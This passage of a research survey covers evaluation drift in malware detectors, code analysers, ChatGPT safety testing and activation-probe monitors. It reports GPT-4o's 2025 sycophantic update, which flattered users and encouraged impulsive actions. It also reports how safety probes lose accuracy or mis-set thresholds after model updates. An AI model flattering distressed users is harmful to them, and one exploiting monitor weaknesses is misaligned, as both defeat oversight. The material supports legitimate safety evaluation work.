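Without retraining, Drebin missed 3,851 of about 7,200 malicious apps in the test and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones, a total of 4,816 errors. If the retrained detector had equal precision and recall, an F1 of 0.782 would mean roughly 1,570 misses and as many false alarms. On that assumption, labelling the first 3,589 apps prevents roughly 1,700 errors, or nearly one for every two labels. Labelling the other 68,000 prevents only about 500 more, or one for every 130 labels.

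Counting errors gives missed malicious apps and false alarms equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. The researchers also tried a change that needs no new labels, raising the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 25%. Misses fell by 1,036 and false alarms rose by 1,191, so total errors increased slightly, but the AUT improved to 0.622. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a missed app harms the user compared with a false alarm.

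Which files analysts label can matter as much as how many. *ADAPT* (2025) cites work in which better selection reduced labelling effort up to eightfold. Kamol and colleagues compared two published methods, each starting with apps from 2013 and using 400 labels a month. On apps from 2018 to 2025, one had an F1 of 0.71 and the other 0.21, lower than the 0.36 of the boosted trees that nobody had updated. The two methods also used different underlying models, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but the result shows that 4,800 labels a year do not guarantee an improvement.

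Simulations like these also use correct labels at every retraining. In practice, antivirus products revise their verdicts, which take about a year to settle, according to Pendlebury and colleagues. An operator can retrain sooner on less reliable labels or wait while users remain exposed to malware the old detector misses.

### Retraining intervals

Retraining every month may be wasteful if little has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only after a drift alarm. One alarm draws a boundary around typical files and tracks the ratio of files outside it to files inside, which requires no labels. Across four types of model and 20 combinations of malware families, models retrained after alarms were almost as accurate as those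 retrained at fixed intervals, and they needed fewer retrainings. However, the models sorted malware into families, which is a different task from separating malware from harmless files. An alarm based on unusual files could miss malicious ones that look ordinary.

The result of a drift measurement also depends on how the analyst divides up time. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained decision trees on successive periods of the EMBER2024 data and measured drift by how much the trees' rules changed. They tried several measures and ways of dividing the data. Only one combination, which used fixed two-month periods, gave a positive correlation between measured drift and lost accuracy for every pair of families.

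Regular retraining should also help the filters that block misuse of language models keep up with new attacks. Human labels are expensive there too, so *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes retraining such a filter on its own labels.

### Rejecting unfamiliar files

A detector can also decline to classify files it does not recognise and quarantine them for an analyst to inspect. In the 2018 *TESSERACT* study, this raised Drebin's AUT from 0.577 to 0.717 but put 10,283 apps in quarantine. Retraining on 709 labelled apps raised it almost as much and required analysts to inspect less than a tenth as many apps. For MaMaDroid, quarantining 3,595 apps lowered the AUT from 0.317 to 0.280.

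Newer results are also mixed. McFadden and colleagues trained a detector by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions and penalises wrong ones. On apps from 2021 to 2023, rejecting 400 a month raised the detector's AUT from 0.61 to 0.75 with Drebin's features, but only from 0.44 to 0.51 with a smaller feature set.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android detectors over 30 months, retraining each one monthly on 50 to 400 labelled apps. For most detectors, setting aside the least certain apps lowered the F1 on the rest, even though the remaining apps should have been easier to classify. One reason is that detectors can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. One detector's errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical of the training data, which a rule for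 rejecting unfamiliar files would let through. The exceptions included four versions of Transcendent, a method that compares each prediction with labelled examples of the predicted class. All four improved with rejection at every labelling budget.

Every detector's F1 declined over the 30 months despite the monthly labels, even with the largest labeling budget. Herzog and colleagues repeated the test for some of the detectors on three older datasets and found a mild decline in one and none in the other two. Monthly retraining was therefore enough only for some periods and collections of apps.

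### Code analysers with nobody to evade them

Programs also change when their developers aren't trying to evade a detector. Static analysers search source code for security flaws without running it, and open-source developers generally have no wish to hide flaws from them. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran fixed versions of three analysers, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 2016 to 2025. Half the snapshots contained a known flaw, and half came from just after its repair. The researchers compared pairs of years using the same projects in both, so that a changing mix of projects wouldn't distort the results. The table shows the average change in F1 for the 2024 release of CodeQL.

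| Years between snapshots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in F1 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

CodeQL's decline is uneven, as Drebin's was, so an uneven decline alone doesn't show that a tool faces an opponent. The nine-year figure comes from a single pair of years and 12 projects. Much of the code is older than the release, so the table mostly shows how CodeQL responds to code of different ages rather than how it aged in use.

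CodeQL also probably did not become worse at finding flaws, because it barely distinguished flawed from repaired code to begin with. The 2024 release flagged 13.1% of flawed snapshots and 13.0% of repaired ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a tool that flags a share r of snapshots at random has an expected F1 of about r/(r + 0.5). For r = 0.131 that is 0.208, the same as CodeQL's actual score. Its F1 may therefore have fallen only because it raised fewer warnings on later code.

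When nobody is trying to evade a tool, its performance can also improve as code changes. Two releases of Infer had a higher average F1 on later code at every gap, although they too separated flawed from repaired code no better than chance. Semgrep's results changed little except at the longest gaps. Its main problem was that in 79% of cases it logged parsing errors or timeouts but reported that the run had succeeded. An analyser cannot find flaws in code it failed to process, but its developers can fix these failures without collecting new labels.

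## AI assistants whose users and uses change after release

A general-purpose AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT has to respond to whatever people type. The same model may edit a job application, explain fractions to a child, translate from Urdu to English and reply to someone who feels hopeless. This makes it harder to choose test cases for an assistant than for a malware detector, which has one job and whose developers know what kinds of file to test it on. The assistant's population is all the conversations people have with it in a given period. No single set of test prompts can represent them all, and the mix of conversations keeps changing after release.

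### What a pre-release test takes for granted

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on prompts that might lead to harmful responses and count the failures. When they choose the prompts, they make assumptions about who will ask, in which language, for what purpose and for how long. A strict diet plan may be reasonable for an overweight adult but dangerous for a thirteen-year-old, who might ask for it in the same words. Someone who asks what a medicine does may be revising for an exam or deciding whether to stop taking it.

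Longer conversations are more likely to include a harmful reply, even if the model responds equally well throughout. Suppose each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful. A test with one reply per conversation will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, but a conversation with 100 replies has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one harmful reply. Later replies can also be worse than early ones. In 2025, OpenAI listed long conversations among the situations in which ChatGPT's safeguards could fall short.

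A safety score does not estimate how often an assistant fails in use. Testers deliberately pick difficult prompts, because most everyday requests give a model little opportunity to do harm. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its tests are "not representative of average production traffic". To estimate the failure rate in use, a developer needs results for each kind of user and conversation, and needs to know how common each kind is.

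### How a fixed model can fail more often

If group j accounts for a share wⱼ of conversations, and the model fails in a share rⱼ of that group's conversations, then

overall failure rate = Σ wⱼrⱼ, summing over all the groups

Imagine an assistant with only two groups of users. The numbers here are invented.

| | Adults at work | Minors seeking companionship | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
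| Failure rate within the group | 0.1% | 1% | |
| Share of use at release | 98% | 2% | 0.118% |
| Share of use later | 85% | 15% | 0.235% |

The overall failure rate doubles even though the model has not changed and fails each group as often as before. This is covariate shift, like the lender's influx of self-employed applicants. A developer who reruns the original test will get 0.118% again, because the test still has the original mix of users. The developer also needs to look for problems in a different group, because minors' share of failures rises from 17% at release to 64% later.

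The original test may include too few minors to measure the failure rate for them. A random sample of 10,000 conversations at release would contain about 200 from minors. On average two of those would fail, and there is a 13% chance that none would. If the developer instead tested 5,000 conversations from each group, about 50 of the minors' conversations would fail. The developer could then recalculate the overall failure rate whenever the mix of users changed.

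A change in users can also hide an improvement in the model. If the developer halves the failure rate among minors to 0.5% while their share grows to 15%, the overall rate still rises, from 0.118% to 0.160%. The developer has to run both versions on the same conversations to isolate the effect of the new model. Running one version on both older and newer conversations can isolate the effect of the change in users, but only approximately, because what a person types next depends on the previous reply.

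### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

The most detailed records of how ChatGPT's users have changed come from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers consumer accounts from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. The team classified the conversations with automated tools instead of reading them. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, gives further figures in his newsletter, forklightning.

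| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Users with typically feminine names | 37% (January 2024) | 52% (July 2025) |
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% (mid-2024) | 73% (mid-2025) |
| Messages about writing | 34% (mid-2024) | 24% (mid-2025) |
| Messages about technical help | nearly 12% (mid-2024) | 5% (mid-2025) |

The gender mix of users began changing earlier than the table shows. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 80% of the earliest users had typically masculine names. Work messages grew 3.4-fold in the year to mid-2025, but their share fell because other messages grew eightfold.

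Deming reports that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within groups of people who had signed up at about the same time. This suggests that the growth came more from existing users changing their habits than from newcomers with different interests. However, a group's average can also change when some members leave. Somebody who moves their work to an employer's account disappears from the data, which cover only consumer plans. Programmers may also have moved to specialised tools. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that Codex, the company's coding product, is probably drawing technical work away. Whether people changed their habits or took their work elsewhere, the population has changed for a developer testing the model behind consumer ChatGPT.

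Later company reports show the user base continuing to spread across languages and age groups. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active adult users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users and a growing share of messages from people over 35 in almost every country. In France and Czechia, that share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

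The trends in gender, language and age, and Deming's finding about sign-up groups, come only from OpenAI's data. OpenAI infers gender from first names and relies on users to state their age, according to its *Signals individual data* (2026). Outsiders can download the totals but not the conversations behind them.

There is some outside evidence on what people use ChatGPT for. In a separate study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, while work and coursework each accounted for about a fifth overall. Health was the most common topic in India and Brazil, and Urdu–English translation was the most common in Pakistan.

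The participants did paid online tasks and many were students, so these shares do not describe whole countries. The researchers also used OpenAI's models to sort the conversations, although a human reader agreed with 88% of the labels for work, coursework and personal use. The study supports OpenAI's finding that most use is personal, but it cannot confirm the company's worldwide percentages.

### Children and teenagers

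OpenAI leaves people under 18 out of its figures on languages and regions, so most evidence about minors comes from surveys. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. Among 13-year-olds, 73% had. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 and nearly half of the teenagers used AI at least weekly.

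If the sample was spread evenly across ages, it included about 135 children of each age, so the figure for nine-year-olds has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Even allowing for that error, the figure is far above zero. Common Sense Media (2026) can't show how fast AI use has grown, because earlier editions of the survey didn't measure it.

Children's reasons for using assistants are less clear. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports that most say they turn to chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. But only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones told Common Sense Media that they enjoy AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed chose ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. Digital Wellness Lab's *See what happens when we amplify youth voices* covers nearly 2,850 teenagers aged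 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. Learning and research were the main uses in all three countries.

Gallup worked with the same laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital on a larger survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier or something else explained both.

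Gallup measured the share of young people who used any AI product for companionship (33%), while OpenAI measured the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection (1.9%) among ChatGPT users of all ages in its sample. If a third of users devoted one message in twenty to companionship, it would make up about 1.7% of all messages. A developer who sampled messages at random would then see little companionship use, even though a third of users sometimes relied on the assistant for it.

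### Facts and language after the training data end

An assistant can lose validity even if the same people keep asking the same questions, because its training data end before release and the world keeps changing. A country may have a new leader, or the tax a small firm owes may have changed. The same question then has a different correct answer, which is concept drift. Questions about events after the training data end are new inputs, which is covariate shift.

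A model's knowledge starts to age when its training data end, before its release. Suppose that 5% of the facts people ask about change each year and that the training data end nine months before release. On release day, 1 − 0.95⁰·⁷⁵, or 3.8%, of those facts are already out of date. Two years later the figure is 13%. The real rate depends on the subject, since capital cities rarely change and prices change daily.

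How much trouble outdated facts cause also depends on what people use the assistant for. Current affairs was the second-largest topic among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Nigerian participants, at 7.0% of conversations, so outdated facts would probably cause them more trouble than they would cause someone translating a letter. Deming found that information-seeking was one of the fastest-growing uses worldwide. If that growth continued, a model would give more outdated answers even if its facts went out of date at a constant rate.

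Language also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) and *Hatevolution* (2025), described earlier, suggest that language models can be sensitive to the date of a text, but neither measured how often an assistant gives users a wrong answer because its knowledge is out of date.

Many assistants can search the web, which gives them newer facts without any change to their parameters. This helps only if the assistant runs a search when it needs one and finds a reliable page. A developer can test this by asking questions whose answers changed after the training data ended, once with search on and once with it off. The difference in accuracy shows how much search makes up for the model's outdated knowledge.

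### Changes in how people rely on an assistant

People also use an assistant differently as they get used to it. In OpenAI's June 2026 data, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, and they had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it can't fall, even if someone tries a task once and never does it again. The increase in messages is better evidence of growing reliance, but both figures come only from OpenAI.

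Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that individuals' use changed over a longer period. They classified conversations as asking for information, asking for a task to be done, or expressing feelings, views or reflections. They then compared the first three and last three active months of 449 people with long histories, typically 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and rose for 81% of participants. Because the comparison covers the same people, an influx of new users cannot explain the increase.

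The size of the change is less certain. By the end of the study, the classifier labelled about a fifth of conversations as expressive, up from a few percent. But when a researcher checked a sample, only 35% of the conversations labelled expressive belonged in that category, and the classifier had missed 22% of the truly expressive conversations. At these rates, a measured share of 20% means a true share of about 9% (20 × 0.35/0.78). Wrongly labelled conversations, many of which combined personal details with an ordinary request, would make up about 13% of all conversations at the end of the study. They must have become more common too, because the classifier labelled only a few percent of conversations as expressive at the start.

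The researchers could not tell whether users had learned to share more or newer models had encouraged them to, because ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family during the study and its replies became more conversational. Comparing people who joined at different times does not fully solve this problem. Time since joining equals the current date minus the joining date, so the trends associated with these three variables are as hard to separate as those of age, calendar year and birth year.

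Whatever the cause, the change affects which tests are relevant. A researcher read 400 expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. One person listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine did. A test of medical facts would not include the person's worries, and a test of emotional support might not include the medicine. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore argue that developers should test the two together.

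There is also a reason to test in more languages. In India, 88.6% of conversations that requested a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones. Most of this gap arises because people discuss different topics in different languages; within the same topic, the typical gap was 0.8 percentage points. An English-only test would still leave out a larger share of expressive conversations than of task requests. The study did not check whether ChatGPT's replies were less safe in other languages.

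### OpenAI's new tests for distress

OpenAI changed its safety tests in 2025 after seeing how people used ChatGPT. The first problem that year came from an update to the GPT-4o model on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

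Excessive agreement became a more serious flaw in ChatGPT as people's use of it changed. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus for the company. Agreement that would be a nuisance to someone editing a report can be dangerous for someone in a crisis. OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

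In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users were in distress. The Decoder reports that about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on the assistant. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI called the estimates rough and said the categories overlapped. A single set of estimates cannot show whether distress was becoming more common, but even if a group stayed at 0.15% of users, growth from 800 million to a billion weekly users would add 300,000 people to it.

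OpenAI also created tests for emotional reliance and for mental health. It used them to compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with an update released on 3 October. A language model graded the responses. The table shows the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policies on the new tests and on two of the other safety tests.

| Test | August version | October version |
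|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |

The update reduced failures by 95% on the emotional reliance test and 90% on the mental health test, but by only about half on self-harm intent. OpenAI ran both versions on the same tests, so these figures reflect a change in the model rather than in its users.

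The August results show that a model can improve and still do badly. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Yet the August version failed nearly three-quarters of the new mental health test, created after the model's release. The test consists of difficult cases, so its failure rate cannot be used to estimate how many distressed users received a harmful reply.

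The evidence for the improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests, which the company developed alongside the update and which may therefore favour the update. A stronger check would use conversations that outsiders chose and the developers had not seen. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within a year showing whether the harms had become less common. Such figures would need to separate the effect of safer replies from changes in who was using ChatGPT.

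After the update, OpenAI kept its tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, and added them to the standard set it runs on new models. That set already covered suicide and self-harm. Later models are therefore tested on kinds of conversations that became common enough for the company to notice only after earlier models were released.

### Predicting users' ages

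TechBriefly (2025) reports that OpenAI also introduced parental controls and a system that tries to identify children automatically and apply stricter safeguards to them. A child can enter a false birth date, and the Common Sense Media survey suggests that many get past age limits. That survey covers AI chatbots in general and does not compare results from before and after OpenAI's change, so it cannot show whether age prediction works.

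Suppose, in the invented example from earlier, that such a system recognises 80% of minors and that stricter safeguards cut the failure rate for those minors from 1% to 0.2%. The failure rate among all minors then falls to 0.36%. With minors at 15% of use, the overall rate drops from 0.235% to 0.139%, still slightly above the 0.118% at release.

Age prediction also wrongly flags some adults as minors, so the share of minors among users affects how often a flag is right. If the system wrongly flags 5% of adults, 25% of flagged conversations come from minors when minors make up 2% of use, and 74% do when they make up 15%. The system could also become less accurate over time if teenagers who dislike the restrictions learn to write like adults, or if adults start to use ChatGPT for things that mainly teenagers used it for before.

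## Graders, monitors and benchmarks that go out of date

An assistant's safety score can change because the assistant has changed, because its users have, or because the tool that measures safety has. For example, updates to Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, altered a language model's place in a toxicity ranking. Developers also rely on human reviewers, classifiers applied to a model's internal states, and fixed sets of test prompts, all of which can go out of date.

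### A stricter reviewer

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara conducts tens of thousands of interviews a week. From late March 2026, the firm had reviewers watch recordings and score them against a checklist covering nine areas, such as conversation structure, audio quality and latency (the delay before the agent replies). The study covers 2,611 interviews in 14 batches and averages the nine scores into one index.

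The raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the reviewers had changed. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. On interviews from the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

Apart from sampling noise, a batch's average score is

average = θ + Σ sᵣγᵣ, summing over the reviewers

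where θ is the agent's reliability on A's scale, sᵣ is the share of the batch that reviewer r scored, and γᵣ is how much higher or lower that reviewer scores than A. On 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. Since 9 May, the raw average had risen by only 0.13, while the agent had improved by 0.48 on A's scale.

Zhang and Esposito separated the two effects with a regression that estimates a constant for every batch and every reviewer. This works only because the reviewers overlapped. The regression can estimate differences in severity from batches that more than one reviewer scored, and changes in the agent from each reviewer's scores across batches. If B had simply replaced A, it would have been impossible to distinguish a stricter reviewer from a worse agent. After this adjustment and smoothing to reduce noise, the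 index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also show a clear improvement.

B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations lower than A's on latency but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, so adding one constant to all of B's scores would not have made them match A's. The two disagreed most on matters of degree, such as when a pause is too long, and hardly at all on events such as frozen video. B was stricter than A on the checklist but flagged fewer critical failures.

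The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. In the nine batches that A and B both reviewed, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would produce, but it showed no trend. If A alone had become more lenient after May, the gap should have widened. Both could still have become more lenient together, or A could have done so before B arrived. People who label hate speech also change as they work. The firm could check for this by mixing some undated recordings from March into a later batch.

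The measurement had two other faults, both unrelated to severity. First, when a candidate lost the connection and rejoined, the system could start a second recording that overwrote the first, and a reviewer might then have blamed the agent for the damaged file. Out-of-sync sound and picture accounted for 73% of critical failures, and nobody knows how many of those were recording errors. Second, the checklist was incomplete. For one test version of the agent, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 while the nine checklist scores hardly changed, evidently because the reviewers had noticed a problem the checklist didn't cover.

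### Movement between releases

The firm's change log lists three releases that affected Zara's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. But the largest single shift in the adjusted index, a rise of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the April release. Someone may have changed a setting outside the logged code, or the supplier of the underlying AI model may have updated it without changing its name. The mix of candidates had also changed, with software jobs growing from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

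Zhang and Esposito used this movement to estimate how long a test result stays informative. They treated reliability as a random walk, so that h weeks after the last batch the uncertainty about it has a variance of

P + qh

where P is the variance just after that batch and q is the amount added each week. Their results imply a P of about 0.003 and a q of 0.0074. After about five weeks the standard deviation reaches 0.20, the size of the change around the April release, and the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had occurred.

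The 95% interval for this figure runs from 1 to 21 weeks, and the estimate depends largely on the jump in late May. When the researchers excluded that jump as well as the releases, the estimated weekly movement dropped to zero, which would mean that a test result never expires. A random walk spreads change evenly over time, but Zara's index moved in a few steps. Five weeks is therefore a rough guide to the risk of relying on the change log, but a poor basis for a schedule.

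### Support tickets and the limits of one deployment

Support tickets gave the firm a second measure that did not depend on the reviewers or the recordings. Between May and September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly level while the number of interviews about doubled.

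This supports the finding that Zara improved, but not the timing. Tickets per interview rose in June and July before they fell, even though the index had already made its largest gain by 1 June. Over the summer, fewer candidates came through personal referrals, and people with no contact at the firm may be quicker to report a problem. That difference would have raised the number of tickets, so it cannot explain the relative decline, but it makes the size of the improvement harder to judge.

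The study cannot show whether the reviews caused the improvement, because every candidate used the same agent and there was no unreviewed version to compare it with. Code changes did not cluster around the dates when results came in. About 63% fell within a week after one of those dates, compared with 67% expected by chance. But this test is weak, since it detected the link only 37% of the time in simulations where every code change was a response to a review. Zhang and Esposito recommend that firms record which finding prompted each repair and deliberately vary how much reviewing they do. Even then, one firm's results would not show how quickly other agents change.

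### Monitors that read a model's internal states

Some checks work inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that multiplies each number in one of these lists by a learned weight and adds up the results, as a simple hate-speech filter does with word counts. If the total reaches a threshold, the monitor flags the prompt, for instance as a harmful request. This takes far less compute than running a second model to check each prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite research that informed the use of such probes against misuse of Google's Gemini.

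When a developer updates the model, the same prompt produces different activations, but the monitor still applies its old weights to them. Duan (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained monitors for four tasks on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran them unchanged on updated versions of those models. The tests covered twelve kinds of update, six layers and five training samples, which gave 2,520 usable combinations.

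Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training) that adds a small set of new parameters. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
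| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The losses depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more for 57% of the monitors meant to detect personal information, but for only 8% of those meant to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. The personal-information monitors were weaker to begin with, and some of the updates had specifically trained the model to handle such information differently.

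Duan also tried to predict the losses before testing the updated models, using details of the update, the monitor and the original activations. For kinds of update that the predictor had not seen, its ranking of the losses correlated with the actual ranking at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model it had not seen, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller lead than the 0.05 Duan had required for success. The study included only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from in that test. Such predictions can help a developer decide which monitors to retest first but cannot replace retesting.

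### Repairing a monitor

Across 42 combinations, retraining a monitor on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. At that rate, a monitor whose AUC had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. The updated models still contained the information needed for monitoring, but the monitors' old weights no longer extracted it properly.

Retraining requires labelled examples. Duan's alternative uses unlabelled prompts, which the developer runs through both the old and the new model. The developer then fits a map that converts the new model's activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old monitor to the result. In a test of 216 monitors, this repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan's standard was lenient, since a monitor counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, but typical results were much better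 than the standard required. Monitors for personal information, for example, returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Fine-tuning does not always do so much damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that monitors trained on base models stayed about as accurate on later versions in four model families. Shire and Kim also found almost no change in AUC across 18 tests of updates to public models. Their monitors averaged activations over many words of the prompt and used whichever layer had worked best, while Duan's read only the end of the prompt at six fixed layers, which may explain part of the difference in results.

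### Stable rankings and broken thresholds

A monitor can stop working even if its AUC does not change. Shire and Kim set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version and kept the same threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, so none of the monitors would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria.

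In the worst case for false alarms, the share of harmless prompts that the monitor flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. With the next version of the tuned model, false alarms almost disappeared, but the monitor caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. An operator tracking the number of alarms might have mistaken this for an improvement.

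Resetting the threshold solved most of the problem, as it did for the iris matcher whose adult threshold rejected many children. Shire and Kim used the updated model to score stored harmless prompts, then chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This needed no new labels and restored the false alarm rate in all nine tests in the first half of their study. Converting the activations, as Duan did, was less reliable. With one way of fitting the conversion map, the false alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

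If the assistant's users have changed since the developer stored the prompts used to reset the threshold, the monitor may flag far more or far less than 1% of today's harmless prompts.

Updating a model to fix drift can therefore break the checks around it. For example, a developer might successfully fine-tune an assistant on recent conversations so that it responds better to distressed teenagers. But a monitor that nobody retested might then miss half the harmful requests it used to catch. To avoid this, the developer has to test the monitor with the updated model before release, using recent harmless prompts to measure the false alarm rate and labelled harmful prompts to measure the detection rate.

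### Why benchmark developers rarely update their work

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who develop such benchmarks in universities and companies (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). The developers knew that changes in the world could make their benchmarks less valid. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Another, who works on mental health, described "playing catch up" with online communities that keep finding ways around safeguards.

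Only one of the five updated a benchmark regularly. The other four had made no changes since publication and planned none. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but never learned whether anybody was using it, and so lost the incentive. The mental health researcher would have needed new data that were hard to obtain. In general, updates took time and money and brought little reward.

The developers were also more worried about other problems, even though the interviewers tried to keep the conversation on changes in meaning. Benchmarks stop being useful when every model gets nearly full marks. Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can also end up in the training data of new models, which then score well on those prompts without being safer in general. Because of such leaks, the developer who made regular updates estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset. That date could be too late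 if a new kind of harm appears first.

Those who worked in companies said they evaluated their own products with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. They kept adapting these tests in response to user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. The internal tests are probably more current, but outsiders can rarely examine them.

A sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media, cannot show how common this neglect is. Two larger reviews suggest that researchers more widely pay little attention to the age of evidence. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and assigned only 14 to validity over time, compared with 105 to how agents behave. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that tested generative AI. The newest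 model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies by hand for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

Iacono also notes that the age of a model matters more for some conclusions than for others. A ranking of current models can be wrong after one new release, while a finding about how far students trust AI may hold for years. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that benchmark makers name whoever is responsible for maintenance and state in advance what would lead them to revise or retire the benchmark. This would tell users whether anyone maintains the benchmark, but it would not fund the maintenance.

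### An expiry date for test evidence

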